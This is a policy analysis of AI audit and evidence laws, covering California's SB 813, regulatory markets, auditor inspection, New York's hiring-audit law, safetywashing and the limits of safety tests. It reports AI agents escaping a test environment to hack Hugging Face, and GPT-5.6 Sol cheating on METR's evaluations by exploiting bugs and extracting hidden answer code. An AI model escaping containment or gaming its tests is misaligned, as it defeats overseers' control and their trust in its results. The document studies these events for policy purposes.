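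Suppose criminals use an audited model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer. Under the first version, the developer could have won by showing its certificate, even if it had been careless. Under the second, the court would have assumed that the developer was careful until the hospital proved otherwise, which would be difficult without the developer's internal records. Under the final law, the court can weigh the audit with the other evidence. Mondaq's article on the two laws suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but describes the exact meaning as unclear. An audit that revealed problems might also help the hospital, especially if the developer never fixed them.

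Legal protection gives companies a reason to volunteer for audits in states that don't require them. Without it, a company might avoid an audit for fear of creating evidence that an opponent could use in court. Protection also lets a careful developer know in advance what the law expects of it.

But a developer that cannot lose a lawsuit has less reason to fix dangers its certifier missed. If a model has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, the expected damage is $20 million a year. A safeguard that costs $5 million and halves the risk would prevent $10 million of that expected damage. A developer liable for the damage gains by installing the safeguard, while one with full immunity only loses $5 million. The certifier could insist on the safeguard only if it knew about it, and it usually knows less about the system than the developer does. Victims would also bear the losses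 from any mistake. The weak protection in the final law avoids most of this harm but gives developers little reason to sign up.

### A market of licensed verifiers

SB 813 is a weak form of an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They propose that a government should set a required outcome, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators whose methods can achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would check whether each regulator achieved the outcome and withdraw the licence of any that did not.

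Private regulators can pay the salaries that AI experts command, and they can replace an outdated test without waiting for a new law. One firm might specialise in testing by human hackers and another in secret tests run inside enclaves. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model, argues that AI changes too fast for legislators to write perfect rules and leave them unchanged (Fathom, 2026). The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) lists Fathom as the source of SB 813, and Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised Newsom in November.

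SB 813 doesn't require developers to buy anything and has the state set no outcome, though both are essential parts of the scheme. The FRONTIER Act comes closer. According to Fathom, the bill sets a single standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and lets the government revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proves inadequate. Fathom also wants the government to have more tools for making companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

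Regulators of self-driving cars can be judged by outcomes, since cars crash often enough to compare one regulator's record with another's. AI catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose the developers under a strict verifier have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and those under a lax one have a 3% chance. After five years, the strict verifier would have a 95% chance of a clean record, and the lax one an 86% chance. A government that looked only at catastrophes would probably see no difference between them. To tell them apart, the government would have to compare near misses, repeat some of the tests, or plant known flaws and see which verifiers found them.

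Competition can also reward leniency. If five verifiers each had an independent 80% chance of rejecting a dangerous model, a developer that could try them one after another without disclosing rejections would have a 67% chance of getting at least one approval. Credit rating agencies had this problem before 2008. Requiring verifiers to publish rejections would help, and so would letting the state choose the verifier, which Newsom's experts asked California to consider. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing about "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, which the experts' proposal would also ease.

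The grounds for punishing a verifier have changed too. Under an earlier version of SB 813, the attorney general could have revoked a certifier's status if a model it had certified caused significant harm, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Under the final law, the agency must consider failures such as false statements, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity, but the law does not mention harm. This is fairer to a verifier that did good work and was unlucky, but the agency will need some other way to judge the quality of an audit.

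### Inspecting the auditors

Financial auditing offers a model. The American accounting profession largely supervised itself until Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. A firm must now register with the board before it can audit a company listed in the United States. The board writes auditing standards, inspects firms and can fine them or cancel their registration. Inspections are annual for firms with more than 100 listed clients and at least every three years for other firms that audit listed companies. Inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and judge whether the firm gathered enough evidence for its opinions.

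An equivalent body for AI could choose a few audits each year, repeat some of the tests and read the auditor's notes, without having to examine every model. Auditors would not know in advance which audits it would choose, so they would have a reason to do all of them properly. California requires auditors to keep their records, and the state can investigate alleged violations. But SB 813 does not require the agency to inspect any audits, and verifiers describe their own methods in their annual reports.

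The accounting board's record is mixed. In its 2023 inspections, 46% of the audits it reviewed had at least one serious deficiency, meaning the auditor had not gathered enough evidence. The board picks riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower, and a poor audit doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong. Still, two decades after Congress created the board, its inspectors were finding a great deal of inadequate work that the public would not otherwise have known about.

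A supervisor's inspection plans can also leak. Former employees of the board helped the accounting firm KPMG obtain confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG staff used the lists to review and correct those audits, and the firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI regulator would have to protect its list of planned inspections as carefully as evaluators protect their test questions.

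### The Boeing 737 MAX and regulators who know too little

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the work of certifying an aircraft, and it did so with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

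Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful late in development, increasing how far the software could move part of the tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA staff did not know about the change. The final report of the US House transportation committee (2020) described a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. The pilot considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test but did not tell the agency.

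Independent AI verifiers would not work for the developer, so they would be freer to report bad news. But they could miss a change made after they finished their work, such as a new tool or a weaker filter. The law would need to require developers to report such changes, and the regulator would need staff who could tell which ones mattered.

Airlines kept an excellent safety record for decades while manufacturers did much of the certification work. Congress tightened this system after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes but kept it. Delegation worked less well when the FAA no longer understood the part of the aircraft whose certification it had delegated.

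AI regulators start with much less expertise than the FAA had. In November 2025, California's attorney general announced plans to hire an AI expert and some "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency must set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Their advice will be useful, but an agency without its own specialists may struggle to tell when the engineers are protecting their employers.

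### The case for waiting

Many companies prefer voluntary assessment for now. BSA, a trade association for software companies such as Adobe, opposed SB 813 even though the bill did not require audits. BSA argued that a state-specific framework was premature because methods for assessing AI are still developing. It also thought that the bill did too little to ensure verifiers were competent, and that California should build on national and international standards. It feared that voluntary audits would become compulsory in practice if courts gave weight to standards that had not been defined yet.

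Some of these points are strong. A law that had prescribed particular tests two years ago might now require companies to run tests that all leading models pass or all fail. If a state endorsed the hurried work of overstretched auditors, the public might trust the results too much. Voluntary arrangements have also produced useful findings. For example, METR's questions exposed an error about training in Anthropic's first risk report. A developer that expects a penalty may tell a reviewer less.

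Immature testing methods are a weaker reason to oppose requirements that don't depend on those methods. An auditor can check whether a company published all its test results, reported its incidents and sold the version it tested, even if experts disagree about what the tests mean. The EU's code makes an exception for developers who cannot find a qualified evaluator, and Illinois has left time before its first compulsory audits. Voluntary assessment can't cover a company that refuses to take part, and that company may have the most to hide. A law could require access and honest records now and demand harder judgements later, when auditors can make them reliably.

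### California's suit against OpenAI

California is also trying to hold a company responsible after the fact. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges the incident. The state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. It also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

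OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July and to its stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

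The suit claims that OpenAI engaged in unfair or fraudulent business practices and that its conduct was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. Both claims rest on general law, so a state can bring such a case without an AI audit law. It can also obtain information that a company might not have volunteered. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena in October, and the complaint says that OpenAI told the office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

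SB 53 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but Newsom's September order proposed extending the definition to cover loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that the existing duty may not have covered that attack. A reporting law can fail to produce evidence because its drafters did not foresee what would go wrong.

The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court found 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of people who saw a misleading statement, and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and wants the judge to order changes to its practices. Such an order could include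 outside monitoring, but it would come long after the attack, and a lawsuit is a poor remedy for an irreversible catastrophe.

The allegation of misleading statements matters most for safety claims. If the state wins on this point, developers will have a stronger reason to make sure what they publish is true. They might also publish less, or choose wording too vague for a court to call false. A company that writes "we take safety seriously" runs less legal risk than one that makes a claim outsiders can check. A legal duty to publish specified test results would make it harder for companies to avoid liability by being vague.

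## The case that evidence requirements displace safety work

Requirements to publish results, keep records or admit auditors take up staff time, including that of people who could otherwise be making the company's models safer. Sceptics fear displacement, a shift of effort from making systems safer to producing evidence that they are safe. This can happen without any dishonesty. An engineer who spends a week writing up an old test for a regulator may produce an accurate report but miss a flaw she would otherwise have found that week.

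### How organisations make themselves auditable

The general argument is older than the debate about AI. Michael Power, in *The Audit Society*, describes how auditing spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment, and traces this growth to political demands for accountability and control. Auditors need something to check, and much of what skilled people do leaves no record an outsider could assess. Organisations therefore formalise their work, measure performance numerically and build internal control systems for auditors to examine. Power argues that people expect more from audits than they can deliver.

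Value-for-money audits are one of his examples. According to a case study for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, these audits promised to examine outcomes and the effectiveness of policies but tended to focus on measurable outputs and cost-efficiency. Outcomes are harder to measure. An auditor can count the patients a clinic treated and work out the cost of each visit, but would need years of data to find out whether the clinic made them healthier.

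California's legislators rewrote SB 813 so that auditors would assess a developer's internal controls instead of the safety or security of its system. A developer preparing for such an audit has more reason to improve its procedures and records than to let a researcher spend a month investigating a hunch that a model is behaving strangely, because if the hunch is wrong, the auditor has nothing to approve.

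Critics complained that Power had not explained what makes these effects persist. He acknowledges the criticism in *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024) and points to a model of the audit trail that he developed two decades after the book, in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019). He concludes in the 2019 paper that auditing is not inherently "value-subverting" and may even add value. Power therefore warns about what audits can do to an organisation, but his thesis leaves open whether they will do it to AI developers.

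### When demands for proof delay action

Demands for evidence can also displace government action. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object to the view that regulators should wait for strong evidence of harm. They compare this view with the long campaign against tobacco regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with the company's campaign, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

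A high bar for evidence also gives priority to dangers that are easy to measure. Researchers can easily check whether a chatbot makes openly racist statements, and developers can train it to avoid them. Subtler bias in how it describes different groups is harder to measure and has persisted in models that pass the easy test. Unprecedented disasters leave no evidence until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful launches contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings before its tenth launch, when it was destroyed.

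Casper and colleagues also point out that one prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had ties to technology companies that the article did not name. Those ties are a reason to scrutinize the argument, but they don't make it wrong. The article asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal policy", and Casper and colleagues accept a version of that condition.

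Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on selling a certain kind of model is a substantive rule, and a duty to register it is a process rule. Scientific uncertainty can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, none fully required independent assessments.

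Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 partly because, he argued, policy must rest on empirical evidence. The bill's mandatory audits might have supplied that evidence.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* thus argues for more evidence requirements, though sceptics can use parts of it. Its warning about delay applies less to safety cases, which put the burden of proof on the developer.

The paper is less convincing about the burden of these measures. Nine of the 15 only require documentation. Casper and colleagues reply that documentation is a much lighter burden than a substantive rule, and that the largest developers have already promised to do the most demanding parts. Both points may be true of a company's budget, but whether the measures displace safety work depends on whose time the paperwork takes and what those people would have done instead.

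### The multitask model

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out when rewarding one task draws effort away from another. They discussed a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would concentrate on the tested basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

Applied to AI, the model might describe a safety team that divides its effort between evidence work, which regulators and customers can measure, and other safety work, which they can't. Let *m* be the effort on measured work and *u* the effort on unmeasured work. Each unit of measured work earns a reward of *w*, such as a contract or permission to sell. Each unit of unmeasured work earns *v*, perhaps because staff care about safety or the company fears an accident. The team's cost depends only on its total effort, so it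 chooses *m* and *u* to maximise

*wm* + *vu* − C(*m* + *u*).

If the team moves one unit of effort from unmeasured to measured work, its cost stays the same and it gains *w* − *v*. When *w* is larger than *v*, the team therefore keeps moving effort until the unmeasured effort, *u*, reaches zero.

Suppose the cost is half the square of total effort, and *v* is 5. When *w* is 4, the team puts 5 units into unmeasured work and none into measured work. If a new law raises *w* to 6, the team puts 6 units into measured work and none into unmeasured work. The team works harder, and an outsider who sees only the measured work would conclude that safety had improved greatly.

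In Holmstrom and Milgrom's own example, a builder remodelling a house earns nothing extra for courtesy or attention to detail, so *v* is zero and any bonus for finishing on time leads the builder to neglect the unmeasured work entirely. They conclude that the homeowner should pay a fixed fee with no bonus. This depends on their assumption that people will do a certain amount of work without a special incentive and will divide it as the client asks.

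The collapse to zero depends on *v* staying constant, but the first hours of safety work are probably worth much more than the last. Suppose the first unit of unmeasured work is worth 10 to the team and the value falls steadily by 1 with each further unit. The team again does 5 units when measured work earns nothing, but it still does 4 when *w* is 6, so only some of the unmeasured work is displaced, rather than all of it as in the simpler version.

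The result can also reverse. Testing a model shows engineers where its safeguards fail, which makes the safeguards easier to repair, and records kept for an auditor can help staff trace the cause of an incident. In such cases, doing more of one task makes the other easier. The table uses a cost of ½*m*² + ½*u*² + *smu*, where *s* measures how strongly the two tasks compete, and holds *v* at 5.

| How the tasks interact | Unmeasured effort when *w* = 0 | Unmeasured effort when *w* = 6 |
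|---|---|---|
| They compete fully (*s* = 1) | 5 | 0 |
| They compete partly (*s* = ½) | 5 | 2.7 |
| They don't affect each other (*s* = 0) | 5 | 5 |
| They help each other (*s* = −½) | 6.7 | 10.7 |

Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive how large the reward for measured work should be. If the measurement is free of error, their formula reduces to

B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are how much the regulator values one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, respectively. C₁₂ is how much a unit of one task raises the cost of the next unit of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of each further unit of unmeasured work rises as the team does more of it. In the table's example, C₂₂ is 1 and C₁₂ is *s*. If the regulator values both kinds of work at 10, the best reward is 5 when the tasks compete partly and 15 when they help each other to the same degree. Sceptics and defenders of evidence requirements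 could therefore accept the same model and disagree only about whether C₁₂ is positive or negative for a given requirement.

Whether an evidence requirement displaces safety work probably depends on the requirement. Searching for ways past a model's safeguards is likely to help the people who repair them, but reformatting the same results for regulators in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany probably helps nobody.

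Hiring more people solves the problem only if enough qualified people are available, and evidence work and other safety work need many of the same scarce specialists. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to give measured and unmeasured tasks to different workers, so that strong rewards for the measured tasks don't draw effort away from the unmeasured ones. An AI company could set up a separate team to deal with auditors, but then the people who know the system best would no longer write its safety case. OpenAI's guidelines for training instead hold the leaders of a training run accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. If reviewers can judge the document more easily than the safety of the run, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that those leaders will focus too much on the document.

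### New York's hiring audits

New York City has tested compulsory AI audits in practice since July 2023, though on a very different kind of system. Its Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers that use it must have an independent auditor check it every year for racial and gender bias, and must publish a summary and notify applicants.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for employers' audit reports and notices as if they were applying for jobs. Of the 391 employers they examined, 18 (5%) had posted an audit report and 13 (3%) had posted a notice.

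The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law. An employer might not use hiring software, or might have decided that the law didn't apply to the software it used. The rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties, and outsiders couldn't check either employer's reasoning. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the absence of a report doesn't show whether an employer complied.

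Employers also had reasons not to publish a report. The maximum fine for a continuing violation was $547,500 a year, but a published report that revealed bias could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. The law does not require an employer to fix a biased tool. These incentives depart from the multitask model, in which measured work earns a reward, because producing evidence may have left many employers in New York worse off.

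The published results looked good. Auditors report an impact ratio, which divides the rate at which a group advances by the rate for the most successful group. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Of 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% were above 0.8. But employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish them or stopped using the software in ways the law covers.

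The audits were also weak. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, from 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Many audits lacked information on applicants' race or sex, which can change the conclusion. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, which gives women a ratio of 0.84. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and 8 of them advanced. If all 40 were women, the true ratio would be 0.71. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often have hidden a ratio below 0.8. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules also allowed employers to leave some past data out of an audit if they disclosed the omission.

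Finding these documents took six researchers hundreds of hours, because the city kept no central collection and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. The law did take up skilled people's time, but they were outside critics, who could have spent it examining the software.

City officials did little to enforce the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the responsible city department, covering July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026),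 a summary by an audit vendor, reports that city officials reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

It is still unknown whether the law has reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues concluded that the law's design prevented researchers from finding out. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) now requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

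New York's experience supports the sceptics' claim that a law can produce paperwork of little value. It gives less support to the claim that paperwork crowds out better work, because most employers seem to have produced hardly any paperwork. Some of the New York law's faults would be easier to avoid with frontier AI. The developers are few and well known, so a law can specify each one's duties and require reports to a central office. But it could just as easily repeat the mistake of requiring a test without requiring anyone to act on the result.

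### Safety scores that rise with ability

Evidence requirements could also reward companies for work they would have done anyway. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, compared dozens of models' scores on AI safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with their general ability. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with ability and with the computing power used in training. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean misrepresenting improvements in ability as advances in safety.

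If the correlation between a safety benchmark and general ability is 0.9, ability accounts for 81% of the variation in safety scores between models. A company could then expect its next model to score better just because it is larger. In the multitask model, ordinary development would count as measured safety work, and the company could collect the reward *w* without doing any extra safety work. A regulator that relied on the score would also be rewarding the growth in ability that it was worried about.

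A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate with ability. A model that understands medicine better may give safer medical advice, which benefits users even if the developer wasn't trying to improve safety. Tests of dangerous abilities are supposed to track ability, so a model that is better at hacking should score higher on a hacking test. The criticism applies mainly to tests on which a high score is supposed to show that a model is safe.

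*Safetywashing* describes models and benchmarks from 2024, and the pattern may not hold for newer tests. SecureBio's results for GPT-5.6 Sol are one recent counterexample. The model was unusually good at protein design but refused fewer high-risk prompts than the top performers, so the refusal test evidently measured something other than ability. Ren and colleagues want the field to prefer such measures and to define safety research by goals separable from general progress in AI. This would make safetywashing harder, although any measure can lose its value once people work towards it (Goodhart's law).

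### Faults found and faults missed

Neither *Safetywashing* nor the New York studies measured how AI developers divide their staff's time, so they cannot establish whether displacement is happening there. Measuring it would require records of what safety staff worked on before and after a requirement took effect, preferably both at companies that had to comply and at companies that did not. Researchers would also need to check whether the models became safer, because a team might spend fewer hours on repairs once it had learned from testing what to repair.

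Defenders of evidence requirements point to faults that outside checks have uncovered. The two adversarial tests of internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI found new vulnerabilities and took at most nine person-weeks of testers' time, not counting any help from the companies' staff. If the companies fix these vulnerabilities, as developers have fixed problems that government testers found, then producing the evidence will have directly made AI safer. Outside AI, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat polluted less after an experiment gave their auditors incentives to report honestly.

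Other successes are harder to interpret. METR's questions about Claude's training led Anthropic to correct its first risk report, which gave readers a more accurate account of the risk but did not make Claude Opus 4 safer. The correction could still improve safety if it changed how Anthropic trained later models. A company that responds to reviewers mostly by editing its documents is doing what Power warned about, even if every edit improves them.

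Casper and colleagues give another reason to expect evidence to lead to repairs. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the document in court. If the law requires a written risk assessment, a company can no longer protect itself by staying silent, and any known danger it leaves unfixed becomes a liability. This pressure can fail, as it did with the Nimrod, which kept flying with hazards still open in its safety case.

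The known examples may also make evidence requirements look better than they are, because reports include the faults that testers found but not those that engineers had no time to look for. This makes it hard for sceptics to produce examples of displacement, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that displacement is rare. Developers could make the comparison fairer by stating in each safety report how many staff hours the report took and what they changed in the model or its safeguards as a result.

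## Whether evidence can settle what a safety standard requires

Test results alone can't settle whether a model is safe enough, although one hope behind verifiable claims is that they could end arguments about this among developers, critics and regulators. Anyone who applies a safety standard has to work out what happened in a test, what the test measures and how much risk is acceptable. Good records can show what happened. Research can help show what the test measures and whether its results carry over to real use, although it usually leaves some doubt. No test can show how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on how people weigh the possible harm against the benefits, and on who would suffer the harm.

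### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

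METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

All three figures come from the same records. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It completes three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers exclude those four tasks, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon could therefore be below, at or above 20 hours.

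How to score cheating depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model can complete long software projects as instructed, an attempt that cheats is a failure. But a model that cheated might also have been able to complete the task honestly, so scoring the attempt as a failure can underestimate its ability. Excluding such attempts avoids that problem, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success suits the claim that a model can reach a target by any means, which matters to someone worried about hacking.

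METR considers none of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. If a standard required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon over 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would need them under two scoring methods but not under METR's usual one.

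METR nevertheless concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, which suggested that the model was not far beyond its best rivals. This argument is reasonable but depends little on the time-horizon measurement.

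### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work that could serve both medicine and weapons. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 could use the internet and leading AI models without safety filters, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Nobody taught them laboratory methods. The five tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

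Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

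Other results favoured the AI group. Its members got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group. The researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore reduce the chance of success by about a quarter or more than double it.

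### Who has to prove what

Standards for biological risk often concern "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using a model. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), all its members' thresholds refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, but the companies have not agreed on what these words mean.

Suppose a regulator forbids "meaningful uplift" and defines it as a multiple of the novices' success rate without AI. It accepts a conclusion only if the whole 95% interval supports it. The verdict on the trial's pooled estimate then depends on the definition and on who bears the burden of proof:

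| Smallest uplift that counts as meaningful | If the developer must rule it out | If a critic must prove it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | The developer fails | The critic fails |
| 2 times | The developer fails | The critic fails |
| 3 times | The developer succeeds | The critic fails |

If the definition is 1.5 or 2 times the success rate without AI, whoever has to prove the case loses. A larger trial would help, but it would be expensive. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI and AI makes no difference, a trial would need about 460 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling, six times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited.

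GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon would be even weaker evidence under a standard of "no meaningful uplift". METR measured what the model could do alone, but uplift is the difference a model makes to what people can do. To show that the model gives hackers or AI researchers no meaningful uplift, a developer would first have to defend one of the three scores, then explain how the model's performance alone relates to uplift. A critic trying to prove uplift would have to do the same.

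A regulator could ask for less certainty. Hong and colleagues estimate an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all with a typical task. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their interval implies roughly a 40% chance that the uplift exceeds 1.5x and a 13% chance that it exceeds 2x.

Whether a 13% chance is acceptable depends on what the mistakes would cost. Suppose that doubling novices' success rate would cause an expected $1 billion of damage. A $10 million filter that prevents this damage is worth having if the chance of a doubling is above 1%. Withholding the model might cost $500 million in lost benefits, which would make sense only if the chance were above 50%. The trial would therefore justify the filter but not withholding the model. Someone who put the damage at $10 billion would also support withholding it, since the chance would then need to be only above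 5%. People who accept the same trial could therefore disagree about whether to withhold the model because they value the potential losses differently.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Third parties would decide whether the argument is good enough. But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if its competitors don't.

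### What a biology test measures

Testers can easily measure some things directly, such as whether cells in a dish are alive, but a model's ability to help an attacker is abstract, so they have to infer it from other results. Construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, matters most for abstract qualities like this.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also studied novices and used models of about the same age as those in the laboratory trial. Participants solved biology problems on a computer and had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval: 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI did better than experts who used only the internet.

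A regulator who saw only this study would probably conclude that AI helps novices a lot, while one who saw only the laboratory trial might conclude that it helps them little. Both studies could be right, because a person can choose the correct answer about a procedure without being able to carry it out. People in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, possibly because videos are better at showing how to handle equipment. The models also often suggested incorrect DNA sequences, and a beginner might not notice the errors.

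Neither study measured whether someone could make a weapon. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and materials, and let participants treat the tasks as separate exercises. A real attacker would have to obtain everything and make the whole process work, so success in the trial could overstate the danger. But an attacker might also have better models, more practice using them and more than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

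Salaudeen and colleagues describe other ways a test can fail to support a claim. A test has poor content validity if it omits important parts of the problem, as the laboratory trial did by supplying the materials. It has poor external validity if its results do not hold for other people or settings. Evaluators can also check whether a test agrees with an established measure, but there is no record of AI-assisted biological attacks to compare against, so the link between a test score and a real attack will continue to depend on expert judgement.

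Software tests have similar problems. OpenAI points out in its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluations that a score depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry. It also depends on how much computing the testers can afford. In a cyber test by Britain's AI Security Institute, raising the limit on the tokens a model could process and produce from 10 million to 100 million improved its performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the higher limit, so the better score was still a lower bound on what the model could do.

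The playbook therefore recommends that evaluators match the set-up to the claim. A comparison between two models needs the same tasks, budget and scoring for both. A claim about the most a model can do needs strong elicitation. It also recommends considering the cost of each success. If a hacking attempt costs $50 and succeeds 2% of the time, an attacker would spend $2,500 on average per success, which could be cheap for a criminal group. OpenAI does not cover how to evaluate claims about whether a model is misaligned, and acknowledges that more work is needed.

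These checks can make a test more informative, but evaluators still have to choose what to ask the model and how to ask it. METR believes the wording of its prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Different instructions might therefore have changed the three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Fixing the rules before the test

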